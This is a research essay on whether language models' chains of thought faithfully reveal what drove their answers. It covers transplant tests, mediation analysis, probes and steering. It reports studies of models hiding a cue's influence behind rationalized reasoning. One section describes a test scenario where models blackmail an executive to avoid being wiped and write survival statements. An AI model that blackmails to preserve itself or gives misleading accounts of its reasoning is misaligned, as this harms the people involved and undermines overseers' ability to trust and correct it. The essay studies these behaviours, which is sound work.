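
These results show that a chain of thought that omits the cue is often still connected to how the model reaches its answer, but not that it explains why the model chose that answer. If a professor's opinion biases the steps and the steps lead to the answer, removing them will change the answer, but someone reading them still won't learn about the professor's influence. The forgetting test is also limited to cases where the model gives the same answer with no written reasoning, so for every chain that passed, the cue was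 enough to produce the answer without it. A step can still express something the model relies on in these cases, but they are poor examples of reasoning that produced an answer.

Zaman and Srivastava also tested whether models would mention the cue if sampled repeatedly. They sampled many responses to each question, kept those that followed the cue, and calculated the probability that at least one of k responses would mention it. When the cue was a professor's opinion and k was 16, this probability was close to 90% for Google's Gemma-3-4B. They argue that a model concealing the cue's influence would omit the cue however often it was sampled, so the increase suggests that single responses are merely incomplete. They attribute much of the apparent unfaithfulness to tight limits on how much a model can write.

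But if a model occasionally mentions the cue, the probability that at least one response mentions it rises with k. If Gemma mentioned the professor in 13% of its responses, independently and at the same rate on every question, there would be an 89% chance of at least one mention in 16 tries. The result is therefore compatible with silence in about seven out of eight responses, and a user normally sees only one response. Sampling more responses also didn't make each one longer, so the experiment doesn't show that a lack of space caused the silence. Anthropic found that chains of thought that didn't mention the cue were longer than those that did.

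The other two models stayed below 50% even with 16 tries. When the cue was a metadata tag or a pattern of black squares, extra tries made almost no difference for any of the three. Zaman and Srivastava accept that these cases look like genuine unfaithfulness. The version of their paper published at ACL 2026 adds reasoning models and limits the claim. They write there that they don't regard all chains of thought as faithful, but that missing hint words alone don't prove a chain of thought is unfaithful.

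Another defence of written reasoning is that some cues may be hard to use without it. A model can copy "the answer is B" without writing anything down, but it may need the chain of thought as scratch paper to use a cue that reveals the answer only after a long calculation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, discussed such cues in August 2025 and argued, as Young notes, that chains of thought can be informative even when they aren't faithful. Anthropic had raised a similar possibility about its own experiment, whose questions weren't hard enough to force the models to reason in writing.

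This argument is persuasive for complicated cheating, such as a plan to deceive a grading program, which takes several steps to work out. It gives little reassurance about a user's guess or a leaked answer key, which a model can use without any work. Barez and colleagues add that a model might use its chain of thought for real computation on one prompt and as decoration on another, so researchers would have to check each kind of task separately.

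Barez and colleagues also reply to Zaman and Srivastava. They accept that tests based on mentioning a cue can overstate unfaithfulness, but they consider any notable amount of it dangerous because people rely on these explanations. In a sample of 1,000 papers about chain-of-thought methods, they estimate that 217, including 14 of the 35 medical papers, had central claims that would fail if the written reasoning were unfaithful.

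Barez and colleagues also answer the objection that people rationalise too, so models shouldn't have to meet a higher standard. When a person explains an important decision, others can often check the explanation against documents and other evidence, but people often accept a model's chain of thought without this check. Barez and colleagues don't treat a mention of the cue as proof of faithfulness either, since the rest of the reasoning could still have no effect on the answer.

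Much of this dispute is about whether leaving out the cue is an ordinary omission. Barez and colleagues have the better argument when repeated runs have shown that the cue changed the model's answer. The model had room to mention the professor, and an explanation that doesn't is misleading as well as incomplete, because the reader will misunderstand why the model chose B.

Zaman and Srivastava are right, however, that a reader can infer little from silence alone. They found that a cue can act through a chain of thought that never mentions it, so a reader can't tell from silence whether the cue influenced the reasoning or the reasoning played no part in producing the answer. Silence is also weak evidence about whether the cue had any effect. Suppose a cue determines the answer in 100 responses and makes no difference in another 100 that happen to match it. If the model mentions the cue in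 25% of the first group, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did on average, and in 10% of the second, then 75 and 90 responses are silent. The cue determined the answer in 45% of the silent responses, compared with 50% of all the responses. In this example, silence makes it slightly less likely that the cue was responsible, because a model that didn't use the cue has less reason to mention it, just as agents who had never entered the warehouse in *Murray* would have had no bales to mention to the magistrate.

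## Does the written reasoning lead to the same answer once the cue is removed?

Researchers can test whether a chain of thought carries a cue's influence even when it doesn't mention the cue. They copy the chain of thought into a prompt without the cue and let the model continue. If the model gives the answer the cue suggested more often than it does without the copied text, the text must be pushing it toward that answer.

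### Two routes from the cue to the answer

A cue can change the answer directly, or it can change the model's written reasoning, which then changes the answer. Both can happen at once, because the model has the cue and its own reasoning in context when it answers. Causal mediation analysis can measure the two effects separately by giving the model a prompt with or without the cue, together with reasoning from a run with or without it.

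Suppose a cue points to B, and the model answers B this often in the four combinations:

| | Reasoning from a run without the cue | Reasoning from a run with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt without the cue | 10% | 60% |
| Prompt with the cue | 25% | 85% |

The indirect effect is the change from swapping only the reasoning, which here raises B from 10% to 60%, or 50 percentage points. The direct effect is the change from adding the cue while keeping the original reasoning, which is 15 points. The total effect is 75 points, more than the sum of the two, because in this example the cue and the reasoning reinforce each other.

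A cue, such as a user's guess that the answer is B, can act directly on the model's answer, so that the model answers B regardless of its own algebra. It can also act through the text, by biasing the algebra towards B.

### Moving the text a sentence at a time

Macar and colleagues measured the route through the text with a transplant test. It is the source of their finding of nudged reasoning in 40 chains of thought that reached a professor's wrong answer without mentioning the professor. The model was a 14-billion-parameter one distilled from DeepSeek R1, and the questions came from MMLU. The researchers had run each question 100 times with the professor's opinion and 100 times without it, to find the 40 on which it made enough difference. They then did the following with each chain of thought:

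1. They cut the text off after its first sentence.
2. They pasted that sentence into a prompt without the professor's opinion.
3. They had the model continue from there 100 times, and counted how often it gave the professor's answer.
4. They did the same after the second sentence, the third, and so on to the end.

The more transplanted text the prompt contained, the more often the model gave the professor's answer. It didn't immediately backtrack, even though the prompt no longer included the professor's opinion.

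The middle of this curve, where the text hasn't reached a conclusion yet, is more informative than the end. A finished chain of thought usually states its answer, so a model that continues from there will nearly always repeat it.

Even there, a gradual rise doesn't prove that the cue influenced the model, because the researchers chose texts that ended in the professor's answer. Suppose a model with no cue writes 100 texts, 20 of which end in B. Halfway through, the model has a 40% chance of answering B in 50 of the texts and no chance in the other 50. All 20 texts that end in B come from the first group. Among those 20, the chance of B rises from 20% at the start to 40% halfway and nearly 100% at the end, without any cue.

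An experimenter can avoid this by comparing the cued texts with uncued texts that reached the same answer, or by transplanting every cued text, whatever answer it reached. If the model had written all 100 texts without a cue, the average chance of B would stay at 20% at every cut. A higher average for the cued texts would mean that the cue had changed what the model wrote.

The 30% drop in "Wait"s is evidence that the cue changed the text, and this evidence doesn't depend on the shape of the curve. Macar and colleagues found the drop across all the chains of thought they collected, not just the 40 they picked out. The cue therefore seems to affect whether the model checks its steps as well as which steps it takes.

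### Many small pushes

Macar and colleagues conclude that the cue biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall, how to phrase it and whether to go back over it. These small effects can add up. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a model makes ten such choices and answers B if at least seven favour B. If each choice has a 50% chance of favouring B, the model answers B in 17% of runs. If a cue raises that chance to 60%, the model answers B in 38% of runs.

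If four of the first five choices favoured B and you then delete the cue, the model needs only three of the remaining five. At 50% each, it will get them half the time. The first five choices have raised the chance of B from 17% to 50%, even with the cue gone.

The example also shows that even someone who knew all the probabilities would learn little from such a text about whether the cue was present. A text with seven choices for B and three against is only 1.8 times as likely with the cue as without it.

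But the transplant test can't show that the model was undecided while it wrote. A model that settled on B immediately and then argued for it skilfully would also produce text that gradually persuades a model without the cue. Macar and colleagues accept that their results partly reflect this kind of rationalization, but they think the text is better described as genuine reasoning with a bias. They point out that such cues fail to change the answer more than 80% of the time, which suggests that the pressure is usually mild. However, they studied texts from the cases where the cue worked, and the pressure may have been stronger in those.

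The kind of cue also seems to matter. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, repeated the transplant test on the same model with medical questions. Some prompts contained a false clinical claim supporting a wrong option, while others just stated that the wrong option was correct. For each kind of cue, they took 20 chains of thought that adopted the wrong answer without mentioning the cue, and cut them every four sentences.

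With the false claims, the typical transplanted text made the wrong answer at least 50% likely about 35% of the way through, compared with 72% for the bare answers. A false claim can affect how the model interprets the symptoms from the start because, unlike a bare answer, it gives the model something to reason with.

Linzmayer and Elhadad regard both patterns as consistent with gradual nudging. But the late rise would also fit a model that reasons normally for most of the text and then adopts the answer it was given. They acknowledge a third possibility, that the model simply tends to commit to an answer late, which they could not rule out because they had no comparison with uncued texts.

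They also ran the test in reverse, putting chains of thought that had resisted the cue into prompts that contained it. After the full chain of thought, the typical chance of the wrong answer was 3% when the cue was a false claim and 28% when it was a bare answer. The model sometimes went with the answer in the prompt despite having a complete argument for another option in its own words, which looks like a direct effect of the cue on the answer.

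A cued text may also sway models that didn't write it. The blog post *Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning* describes putting Macar and colleagues' texts into two smaller models, and, judging by its title, the effect carried over. If so, the influence comes from the words and doesn't depend on a signal that only the original model can decode.

### How much goes through the text

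Zaman and Srivastava measured both the cue's direct effect on the answer and its effect through the text, using chains of thought that didn't mention the cue. When the cue was a professor's opinion, the effect through the text was clearly above zero for all three of their small models on all three sets of questions. The direct effect was larger than the effect through the text for Google's Gemma-3-4B on two of the question sets, but smaller for Llama-3-8B on two.

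When the cue was a metadata tag containing the answer, its direct effect on the model's answer was usually larger than its effect through the written reasoning. The reverse was generally true when the cue was a pattern of black squares marking the answers. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that a tag gives the answer away, so the model can take it and rationalize afterwards, whereas a subtler pattern influences the reasoning itself. This explanation is plausible, and the difference resembles the one between bare answers and false claims in the medical experiment.

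One of their examples shows how little the text may need to change. The question was what kind of electrical path a computer needs. Without a cue, Llama correctly wrote that the path must be complete, or "closed". With a tag pointing to "open", it wrote that the path must be "unobstructed" and concluded that it must be open. "Unobstructed" reasonably describes a working circuit, but it is also a good synonym for "open", the wrong answer.

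In another example, about fossilized wood in an Arizona desert, the cue helped. Without it, Gemma wrote that the wood showed trees had once grown there, went through all four options, and then answered that the ancient environment was a desert. With the cue, a professor's opinion in the prompt, it skipped two options and correctly answered that the area had been a forest. The new argument is better, and nothing in it would make a reader suspicious.

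These examples also show a weakness in the measurement. The texts end by stating an answer, so if Zaman and Srivastava transplanted them whole, part of the effect through the text may just be the model repeating the last line. Macar and colleagues avoided this by cutting the text after each sentence, since most of the cuts come before the conclusion.

Zaman and Srivastava also report that cued text works both by making the cue's answer more likely and by making the other options less likely. These are mostly the same effect, because the probabilities can't total more than 100% and one option's gain usually lowers the others.

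They also found effects through the text in some larger models, including Llama-3.3-70B. But for Qwen-3-32B, a reasoning model, the effect was negative when the cue was a tag. In a prompt without the tag, text written with the tag present made the tag's answer less likely than the model's original text did. The tag's influence wasn't passing through the text in those cases, so if the model still gave the tag's answer, the tag must have acted some other way.

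*Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) looks for the same split inside the model. It overwrites the model's internal activity at the words of the chain of thought and compares the effect on the answer with that of overwriting activity elsewhere. In some cases, plausible-looking reasoning had almost no special influence on the answer. This varied by model and task, so a result for one model may not hold for another.

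### Why deleting the cue doesn't clear the reasoning

If a cue in the prompt influenced which reasoning steps the model wrote, deleting the cue afterwards doesn't remove its influence from those steps. A user therefore can't trust the answer just because the same reasoning still leads to it without the cue. In the transplant test, the model keeps reaching the professor's wrong answer when the cue is removed and the reasoning is kept.

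Suppose the officer who looked inside the garage has forty anonymous tips about forty addresses, and he picks the one about this garage because of what he saw. Redacting the televisions from his affidavit would leave a genuine tip that justifies the search, but it wouldn't reveal why he chose that tip. The prompting question is meant to establish that. In the model's written reasoning, the cue's influence also doesn't fade with distance, as attenuation would require, because each further sentence that favours B makes B more likely.

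To learn what the model would have done without the cue, you have to remove the reasoning too and have the model start again. The rate at which it then reaches the same answer, B, is p0. If p0 is 5% and the transplanted reasoning leads to B 95% of the time, the reasoning is a strong argument for B that the model would rarely have produced without the cue.

The test is more useful when the reasoning fails it. If a nearly complete chain of thought rarely leads to B once the cue is removed, the written steps don't account for the answer, and the cue probably supplied it directly. Reasoning that passes could be honest, but it could also be biased or a skilful rationalization.

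### Text the model would have written itself

Another way to test reasoning is to edit it and see whether the answer changes. Under Barez and colleagues' rule, a step is idle if negating it doesn't change the answer. This assumes that the model will continue from the edited step as written, but models often don't.

Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tampered with correct chains of thought from nine open reasoning models. They inserted wrong steps, made-up mathematical facts and paragraphs from Wikipedia, then let each model continue eight times. The models, especially the larger ones, usually still reached the right answer. Expressions of doubt such as "wait" and "let me check" were central to the recovery. Some edits more than tripled the length of the reasoning.

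The models read the text closely enough to find and repair the damage, so an experimenter who looked only at the answers could wrongly conclude that the text didn't matter. When von Recum and colleagues paraphrased the reasoning instead, the new wording had fewer expressions of doubt, and accuracy fell. This makes the missing "Wait"s in cued reasoning more worrying, since a model that doubts itself less may also correct itself less.

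Macar and colleagues tested whether it matters where the inserted text comes from. In their main scenario, a model plays a company's email assistant. It reads that an executive is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. Some models respond by blackmailing him. The researchers inserted sentences that might discourage this, such as an expression of doubt or a question about ethics. They did the same in a whistleblowing scenario.

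The researchers wrote some of the inserted sentences themselves and took others from other models or from other runs of the same model. For a fourth group, they had the model generate several continuations from the insertion point and chose one with the meaning they wanted. They also tested all four sources on mathematics problems. The table gives the share of insertions that had no visible effect on the text that followed.

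| Source of the sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Same model, another run | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% |
| Same model, same point | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |

In the blackmail and whistleblowing scenarios, the model ignored its own sentences least often. They also had much larger effects on its final decision, in some cases eliminating the blackmail or whistleblowing entirely, while sentences from other sources mostly had effects near zero. Sentences the same model had written in other runs did no better than those from the other sources, so a sentence's influence seems to depend on how well it fits the point where it appears, not on who wrote it.

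It is fair to select continuations that express doubt, because what a model writes next depends only on the text so far and on chance. Selecting such a continuation is therefore the same as inserting the sentence that expresses doubt, and no hidden factor could explain both the doubt and the later decision.

The pattern was different in mathematics, where the model most often ignored its own sentences. Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context. A sentence pointing out an arithmetic error makes sense almost anywhere in the working, whereas "However, that's speculative" needs to follow something speculative.

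Outside text can also have large effects when it steers the model more forcefully. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes inserting hints into models' reasoning to steer them away from an item they included in over 99% of their normal responses. The share fell below 15% for the Qwen models, and to 26% or 44% for DeepSeek R1, depending on the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which corrupts one reasoning step and makes the model continue from there, reports that the effect also depends on the difficulty of the task. A small effect from one kind of edit is therefore poor evidence that the reasoning has no influence on the answer.

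The transplant test largely avoids this problem. The same model wrote the text in response to the same question, and if the cue only makes some of the model's choices more likely, the model could plausibly have written every sentence without the cue.

### Stated motives that made little difference

Constructed reasoning leaves out something that influenced the answer, but a chain of thought can also include a reason that had little influence. Models that blackmail the executive often write things like "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which sounds like their motive. Macar and colleagues tested whether such sentences affected the decision.

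The researchers collected 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail from each of four reasoning models. For each sentence, they had the model continue 100 times from the point just before it, to see what happened when it wrote something else. But a model that skips a sentence often makes the same point a few lines later, which is also a problem for the step-removal test. So they kept resampling until the idea no longer appeared, and counted how many rounds that took.

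Statements about self-preservation were the easiest kind to remove in all four models, usually disappearing after one to four rounds. Removing them hardly changed the models' decisions. The change was about 0.001 to 0.003 on a scale where zero means that the decisions were equally likely with and without the statement. For a yes-or-no choice, a score of 0.002 is like going from a 50% chance to 53%. Adding such statements made almost no difference either.

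Sentences that laid out a plan, such as emailing the executive to threaten him with exposure, had larger effects. When the researchers removed each sentence only once and let the idea return, all categories of sentences looked about equally important.

Macar and colleagues suggest that the statements about survival are rationalizations, and that the decision comes from noticing the leverage and making a plan. They have good evidence that writing these statements has little effect on the decision. Their evidence is weaker on whether the models were trying to preserve themselves, and they don't claim to have settled that. Their method removes the idea only from the tested sentence onwards, so earlier statements about survival stay in the text. The emails about the wipe also stay in the prompt, and a model could act on them without writing anything about survival. To test the motive, they would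 have to change the emails so that nobody was planning to wipe the model, and see whether it still blackmailed the executive.

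## Was the answer settled before the reasoning was written?

The transplant test can't show whether a model drifts towards a user's suggestion of B as it writes, or settles on B immediately and then argues for it. Some researchers have therefore looked inside models to find out whether the answer is there before the reasoning starts.

### Looking inside a model

A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, which a series of layers then changes one after another. These intermediate numbers are called activations. Anyone can record an open model's activations at any layer and any point in the text, but they don't come with labels.

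A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a particular piece of information from a model's activations. To build a simple one, they record the activations for a few hundred questions just before the model starts to reason, and sort them by the answer the model eventually gave. They average each group and subtract one average from the other to get a direction, then check how closely the activations on new questions line up with it. They usually report the probe's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

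A probe shows only that the model's activations contain the information. To test whether that information affects the answer, researchers can steer the model by adding the probe's direction to the activations, or subtracting it, while the model runs.

Attribution graphs give more detail. Researchers train a more readable network to imitate parts of the model. Its components, called features, often correspond to recognisable ideas, such as "Texas" or "say a capital". The graph shows which features influenced which others in producing a particular word. Because the graph describes the imitation, researchers check it by suppressing the same features in the original model and seeing whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

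### Working backwards from 4

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used attribution graphs to compare three examples of written reasoning by Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. In one, the model had to find the square root of 0.64. The graph showed it computing the square root of 64, so its written reasoning was faithful.

In the other two, the model needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't work out directly. When nobody had suggested an answer, its stated reasoning described using a calculator it didn't have. The graph showed no sign of calculation, so the answer was probably a guess.

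The third example is the trigonometry problem that Barez and colleagues retell, in which the user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model had to find a cosine and then multiply it by 5. In the graph, features for the suggested 4 and for dividing by 5 combined to produce 0.8, which the model wrote down as the cosine.

Lindsey and colleagues checked this by suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5, which made the model less likely to write 0.8. They also changed the answer the user suggested. In the cosine problem, the working consistently ended at the suggested number. In the square root problem, the model second-guessed itself but always got the right answer.

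This is unusually direct evidence of constructed reasoning, because it shows how the suggestion produced a particular step. But the written steps still contributed to the answer. Once the model has written 0.8, multiplying by 5 gives 4, so this working would probably pass the transplant test. It is misleading because it presents 0.8 as the result of a calculation.

The method gives Lindsey and colleagues a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they published their successes. They also had a clear idea of what they were looking for. Their graphs don't show why the model paid attention to the suggestion, and one artificial example can't show how often models work backwards.

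### Answers that researchers can read in advance

In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for answers already present in five small Gemma and Qwen models before the models wrote their reasoning. The models answered yes-or-no questions about whether a sentence contained an anachronism, a conclusion followed from its premises, an action was socially acceptable, or a claim about sports was plausible. The prompts contained no cue. The researchers trained probes on activations from the end of the prompt, just after "Let's think step by step", and tested them on 500 new questions of each kind.

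They also took questions the models had answered correctly and replaced the written reasoning with either three dots or an edited version that implied the opposite answer. The table gives the range across the five models.

| Task | AUROC before reasoning | Answers changed by dots | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social acceptability | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
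| Sports | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logic | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The probes did worst on logic, where written reasoning helped the models most. Gemma 2 9B, for example, got 65% of the logic questions right without reasoning and 90% with it. This is consistent with the models working out these answers as they wrote, but a low probe score doesn't prove that a model has no answer yet. At least 80% of the correct logic answers stayed correct when dots replaced the reasoning, so the models could often reach them without written steps, even though a simple probe couldn't read them reliably in advance.

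Steering along the probe's direction changed the answer in more than half of cases. Steering by the same amount in random directions also changed many answers, because a large enough disturbance makes a model answer at random. But the probe's direction always changed more answers, especially in the larger models.

The models often wrote reasoning to match the answer they were steered towards. One had originally judged that "telling on people" is inappropriate, but when steered towards yes, it equated telling on people with whistleblowing and called it commendable. Another correctly wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, but then concluded that "Limes is the cheapest" was implausible.

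Cox and colleagues had another model, GPT-5-mini, classify the steered reasoning in a random sample of 200 responses. It grouped 47 with the whistleblowing answer, which used a false premise to support the new conclusion, and 40 with the limes example. The largest group, 108 responses, had both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow. Steering seems to have damaged the reasoning in many of these cases, which makes it harder to treat them as rationalizations of a settled answer.

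The researchers also kept steering while the model wrote its final answer, so they may have pushed it directly towards the word "yes" or "no" without changing an earlier decision. Their method barely worked on GPT-OSS-20B, the only reasoning model they tried. Its early answers were easy to read only for anachronisms, and even there steering rarely changed them.

Steering has worked on other reasoning models, though. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied how two of them decide whether to use a software tool. Probes predicted the decision with an AUROC above 0.9 before the reasoning began. The strongest steering changed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the test and the direction of steering. In one case, a user asked Qwen3-4B for the song "Baby Shark" when its only tool was a volume control. The model normally explained that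 it couldn't play music, but when steered towards using a tool, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100.

### Easy questions and hard ones

How early researchers can read an answer depends on how hard the question is. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They used MMLU, where most questions need only recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which has harder science questions. At many points in each chain of thought, they tried to predict the final answer in three ways:

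- A probe read the activations up to that point.
- Forced answering cut off the reasoning and made the model answer immediately.
- Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, read the text so far and reported whether it indicated a final answer.

On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were accurate almost from the start, while Gemini needed much more of the text. On GPQA-Diamond, all three began near chance and improved at similar rates. Boppana and colleagues call the MMLU reasoning "performative" because the model keeps writing as if the answer were still open.

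They measured this by comparing how fast the probe's accuracy and Gemini's accuracy rose. A difference near zero means the answer became readable in the text about as fast as it did inside the model. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so a sizeable gap remained even on the hard GPQA-Diamond questions. Smaller models in the DeepSeek family settled on an answer later on MMLU, presumably because the same questions were harder for them.

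One MMLU question asked what people meant by the term "New World Order". Before DeepSeek-R1 had written anything, the probe predicted with over 90% confidence that the model would answer B. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, and the probe's reading didn't change.

Another question was about the programming language Python. The probe reached 90% confidence in an option based on how Python 2 works. The model's reasoning then covered how Python 3 differs, and both its text and the probe's reading switched to another option.

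Someone who feels sure of an answer may still check the alternatives, so their reasoning isn't necessarily "performative", or only for show. The Python example shows that such checking can work. The model was about as confident there as it was about "New World Order", and we can tell the two cases apart only because it changed its mind in the Python example.

Boppana and colleagues looked for more evidence in the steps where a model backtracks or reconsiders. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or higher throughout. In those responses, about 2.0% of steps were reconsiderations, sudden realisations or backtracking, compared with 4.5% in the rest. This suggests that expressions of doubt often reflect real uncertainty. But when they checked whether individual expressions of doubt coincided with shifts in the probe's reading, the results were inconsistent.

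### Probes trained on cues

Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes to detect a cue, which none of the probes described so far were designed to do. They used the cue-driven, coinciding and resisting answers from their paired prompts as training data. The models were Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B, and the questions came from MMLU and from tests of algebra, science and common sense.

When the cue was an expert's opinion or a metadata tag, they left out any chain of thought containing the word "hint", "expert" or "metadata", so that the probes would be tested on reasoning that didn't mention the cue. They didn't apply this filter when the cue was a planted earlier answer. They tested the probes only on questions that weren't in the training set.

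Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes could predict to some extent whether its answer would be cue-driven. The reported averages by test and by type of cue ranged from 0.65 to 0.82 AUROC.

Probes applied after the reasoning had to separate answers driven by the cue from answers that only happened to match it. Mirtaheri and Belkin compared them with GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, which read the prompt, the reasoning, the answer and a description of the cue. The probes did much better than GPT-5-nano for Qwen and Gemma, and a little better for Llama. Even probes that used only activations from before the reasoning did about as well as GPT-5-nano with the full text. In the science question where GPT-5-nano missed the influence of a planted tag, the probe scored the answer 0.954 for being cue-driven. But GPT-5-nano is a fairly weak reader, so these results don't show that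 a probe would beat the best readers.

The researchers also trained probes to identify which option the cue had pointed to. When Qwen answered MMLU questions with an expert's opinion as the cue, the probes' accuracy in one middle layer was 0.99 at the start of the reasoning. It fell close to chance (0.25) midway through and rose to 0.95 near the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the cue as it approaches its answer.

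That's plausible, but the dip doesn't show that the cue stopped mattering. The cue stays in the prompt, where the model can use it at any point, and any steps it has already influenced stay in the text. The rise at the end also doesn't show that the cue determined the answer, because the probes for Qwen and Gemma could usually identify the cue's option at the end even when the model had rejected it.

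### What the probes may be detecting

A probe could predict cue-driven answers just by detecting which questions the model finds hard. Suppose a model knows the answers to half of a set of four-option questions and ignores every cue on those, but follows every cue on the rest. Mirtaheri and Belkin point the cue to each option in turn, so each question the model doesn't know gives three cue-driven answers and one coinciding answer, while each question it knows gives three resisting answers and one coinciding answer.

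In this example, a probe that detected only whether the model knew the answer would have an AUROC of 0.9 for picking out the cue-driven answers, and 0.75 for separating them from the coinciding answers alone. So an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.82 before the reasoning could come from the model's uncertainty, even if its answer was not yet settled.

A probe might also detect which answer the model would have preferred without the cue. If that preference matches the cue, the answer is coinciding, and if it doesn't but the model follows the cue anyway, the answer is cue-driven. Such a probe would be very useful because researchers could estimate from one run what they otherwise need a second run to find out. But it wouldn't show whether the model reached its answer through its written reasoning. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open which features their probes rely on and whether those features influence the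 answer.

Training the probe also requires knowing the cue, because researchers have to remove it to label the answers. A probe trained on expert opinions and tags may not detect the effect of an applicant's name. Mirtaheri and Belkin say that less explicit biases still need testing.

### When readable information doesn't decide the answer

A probe may pick up the option a model is about to mention rather than the one it will choose. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this with puzzles in which a model considers several candidates before choosing one. They took activations from just before the model first named a wrong candidate, and before it had named the right one. In Qwen3.5-4B, one probe identified the candidate the model was about to name 97% of the time (chance was 23%). Another probe, trained to identify the final answer from the same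 activations, was right 22% of the time (chance was 19%).

In an exploratory experiment, Han and colleagues then replaced those activations with ones from just before the model named a different candidate. After the swap, the model named that other candidate next in 70% of cases, but its final answer almost never changed.

The researchers found the opposite pattern in Qwen3-8B on MMLU. A probe could read the final answer more easily than the next option the model would mention, and could read it even before the model had mentioned any option. The two experiments used different models, tasks and types of probe, so the researchers can't tell what caused the reversal.

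This problem matters less for probes that read activations before the reasoning starts, because the model usually isn't about to name an option at that point. The problem also can't explain how Mirtaheri and Belkin separated cue-driven answers from answers that only happened to match the cue, because the model is about to give the cue's answer in both groups.

Other evidence suggests that models sometimes use the answer information researchers find. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports that removing the direction associated with an answer from a model's activations changed whether the model was right in up to 55% of cases in one setting, and in fewer cases in others.

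### Early answers and honest checking

A model may have an answer before it starts to reason and still change it during the reasoning. In experiments by Cox and colleagues, probes predicted the answers to the anachronism questions almost perfectly, yet misleading reasoning changed most of those answers. The researchers describe such answers as "held defeasibly", meaning that contrary reasoning can override them.

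In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) found signs of the same thing with one simple question. A user wants to wash a car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Qwen3-8B recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs.

Jo then used a second model, trained to answer questions about activations, to predict Qwen's recommendation just before Qwen made it. The second model predicted "walk" in 10 of the 16 runs that ended in walking and in 5 of the 6 that ended in driving, compared with 17% of the time on unrelated text. So Qwen may have leaned towards walking even in the runs where it eventually gave the right answer, driving. But six runs is very few, and the second model was unreliable. When Jo checked it on text that already contained the recommendation to walk, it was right in 2 of 16 cases with one wording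 of the question and in 11 with another.

If the model would abandon an early answer when the reasoning went against it, that answer is more like a hunch. A mathematician may believe a theorem before proving it, and the proof is still genuine. Most of the early answers Cox and colleagues found were also correct, and no cue had suggested them. They probably came from what the models had learned in training.

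Early commitment is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for constructed reasoning. A model can settle on an answer at the start without a cue's influence, and a cue can bias the reasoning steps of a model that hasn't yet settled on one. A probe reading taken before the reasoning still comes after the model has processed the cue, so it can't show by itself whether the cue influenced the answer. Similarly, proof that officers decided to seek a warrant before writing the affidavit doesn't show whether an earlier look in the garage prompted that decision. To learn what the cue changed, researchers need to compare the reading with one from the same prompt without the cue.

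### Early leanings and gradual pressure

Macar and colleagues found that a professor's opinion usually influenced a chain of thought through many small effects. This is compatible with the finding that probes can predict cue-driven answers before the first word, because an answer can be predictable without being settled.

Suppose a model has a 70% chance of following the cue on half of the questions and a 30% chance on the other half. Even a probe that measured those chances perfectly would have an AUROC of only 0.70. In that case, the model starts with a tendency, and the choices it makes while reasoning determine its answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin ran their models without randomness, so the prompt determined every answer in advance, but that doesn't mean the model had computed the answer before it wrote the reasoning.

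Some studies find that an answer settles suddenly, partway through the reasoning. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut off chains of thought after each sentence and made the model answer, using only questions where reasoning clearly helped. In GPT-OSS-20B, the largest jump in confidence was typically 4.6 times the next largest. That jump came, on average, 43% to 68% of the way through the reasoning, depending on the test, compared with 13% to 23% for a Gemma 4 model.

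The text after that jump had much less influence on the answer. On hard mathematics problems, Scalena and colleagues altered a fifth of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning. The answer stayed the same in 95% of runs when the altered numbers came after the jump, and in 61% when they came before it. The later text often included rechecking, which could still matter if it revealed a mistake.

A sudden jump can be consistent with gradual influence because the two studies measured different things. Scalena and colleagues measured what the model would answer if it had to stop immediately, while Macar and colleagues let it continue and measured which answer it would probably reach. A model halfway through a long multiplication may be almost certain to reach the right product but unable to give it yet. Similarly, each step could make the model more likely to eventually answer B, while its immediate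 answer stays uncertain until one sentence completes the argument.

The kind of cue probably matters as well. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) examines reasoning in which a model eventually agrees with a user, and finds that the sentences committing it to agreement cluster 5% to 15% of the way through. In one of the models tested, a few individual sentences had large effects, whereas Macar and colleagues found many small effects. A model may accept or reject a user's bare suggestion early on.

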